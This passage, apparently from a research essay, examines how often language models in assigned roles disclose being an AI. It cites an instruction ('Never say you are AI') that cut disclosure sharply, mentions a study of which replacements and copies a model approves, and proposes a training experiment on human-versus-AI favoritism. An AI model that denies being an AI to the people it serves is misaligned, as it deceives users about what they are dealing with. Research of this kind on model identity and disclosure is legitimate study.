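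*RealityTest* (2026) placed 17 text models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent and asked them questions written by people. The share of answers in which the model disclosed that it was an AI ranged from 8% to 92%. GPT-4o disclosed this 13% of the time, GPT-5.1 86% and Claude Haiku 4.5 92%. Question phrasing explained more of the variation than the choice of model did (26% against 18%), so a researcher who uses a single question to test whether a model accepts an assigned identity could easily get a misleading result.

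These figures are not rates of acceptance, because both studies count evasive replies as well as outright claims to be human as failures to disclose. A model may also claim to be human only because it is following instructions. In *RealityTest*, adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" cut disclosure to between 3% and 27% in the models that had performed best. That change in what the models said about themselves is no reason to think they had taken on a human identity. An experiment on favoritism should therefore leave out such an instruction, even though including it would make the models look more convinced.

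A job title in a prompt is a weak way to assign a human identity. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found that models given roles such as lawyer or researcher typically still called themselves language models. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen 3 32B answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers steered its internal activity away from the pattern typical of an AI assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo.

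Steering could raise acceptance without adding words to the prompt, which would avoid a new hint. But it also changes other behavior. With strong steering, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose, and a model in that state might divide points oddly for reasons unrelated to being human.

If a model accepts its assigned identity only some of the time, this distorts the calculation that separates a norm from an identity effect. In the earlier invented example, H (the human's points minus the AI's) was +4 under the human identity and 0 under the AI identity, which gave a norm and an identity effect of 2 each. Suppose the model accepts "You are a human" in only half of the sessions and behaves as an AI in the rest. The average H under the human statement falls to +2, and the same calculation gives a norm and an identity effect of 1 each, half their true size. If the model never accepts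 the statement, H is 0 in both conditions and the researcher finds neither a norm nor an identity effect.

A researcher who knows the acceptance rate can correct for this by dividing the difference between the two conditions by that rate. Here, 2 divided by 0.5 gives 4, the original difference. The correction assumes that the statement has no effect in sessions where the model rejects it. That may be false, since a model can reject the statement and still treat it as a hint to favor humans.

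### A trained version of the allocation test

Hao and Ho measured which changes, replacements and copies a model approves, Douglas and colleagues measured which identities it prefers, and the disclosure studies recorded what it says it is. None of these studies required a model to choose between a human and an AI. No published study seems to have trained models to identify as human or as AI and then measured which of the two they favor.

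Hao and Ho's method could be adapted to give a model an identity through training. A researcher would train copies of one open model on short factual statements. One copy would learn that it is a human, another that it is an AI, and a third that it is an AI belonging to a single group that also includes people. A fourth would learn unrelated facts, to show the effect of the training itself. The statements would not mention loyalty, helping, or how humans and AIs treat each other, and would not include the word "allied".

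Each copy would then divide ten points between a human and an AI under the same prompt, with no identity statement. If identity drives favoritism, the human-trained copy should give the human more points than the AI-trained copy does. If the cause is instead a fixed norm of favoring humans, or instruction-following, both copies should split the points the same way. A second round could separate these two explanations by putting the identity statements back into the prompt. If the split changed only then, and the trained copies had accepted their identities, the wording of the prompt would be the more likely cause.

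The second round should also include mismatched pairs, such as a copy trained to identify as human whose prompt says it is an AI. These would show whether the trained or the prompted identity has more influence.

Training would still leave imitation as an alternative explanation. A copy that has learned to call itself human may imitate how people in its original training text treat machines, and filtering the new statements cannot remove that text's influence. Training another copy to identify with an arbitrary group, such as Blue, would show how much favoritism arises without associations about humans and machines.

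The researcher should train each version several times, because Hao and Ho trained each only once and could not tell how much the results vary between runs. Their two sets of figures are also a reason to report every result relative to both the untrained model and the other trained copies.
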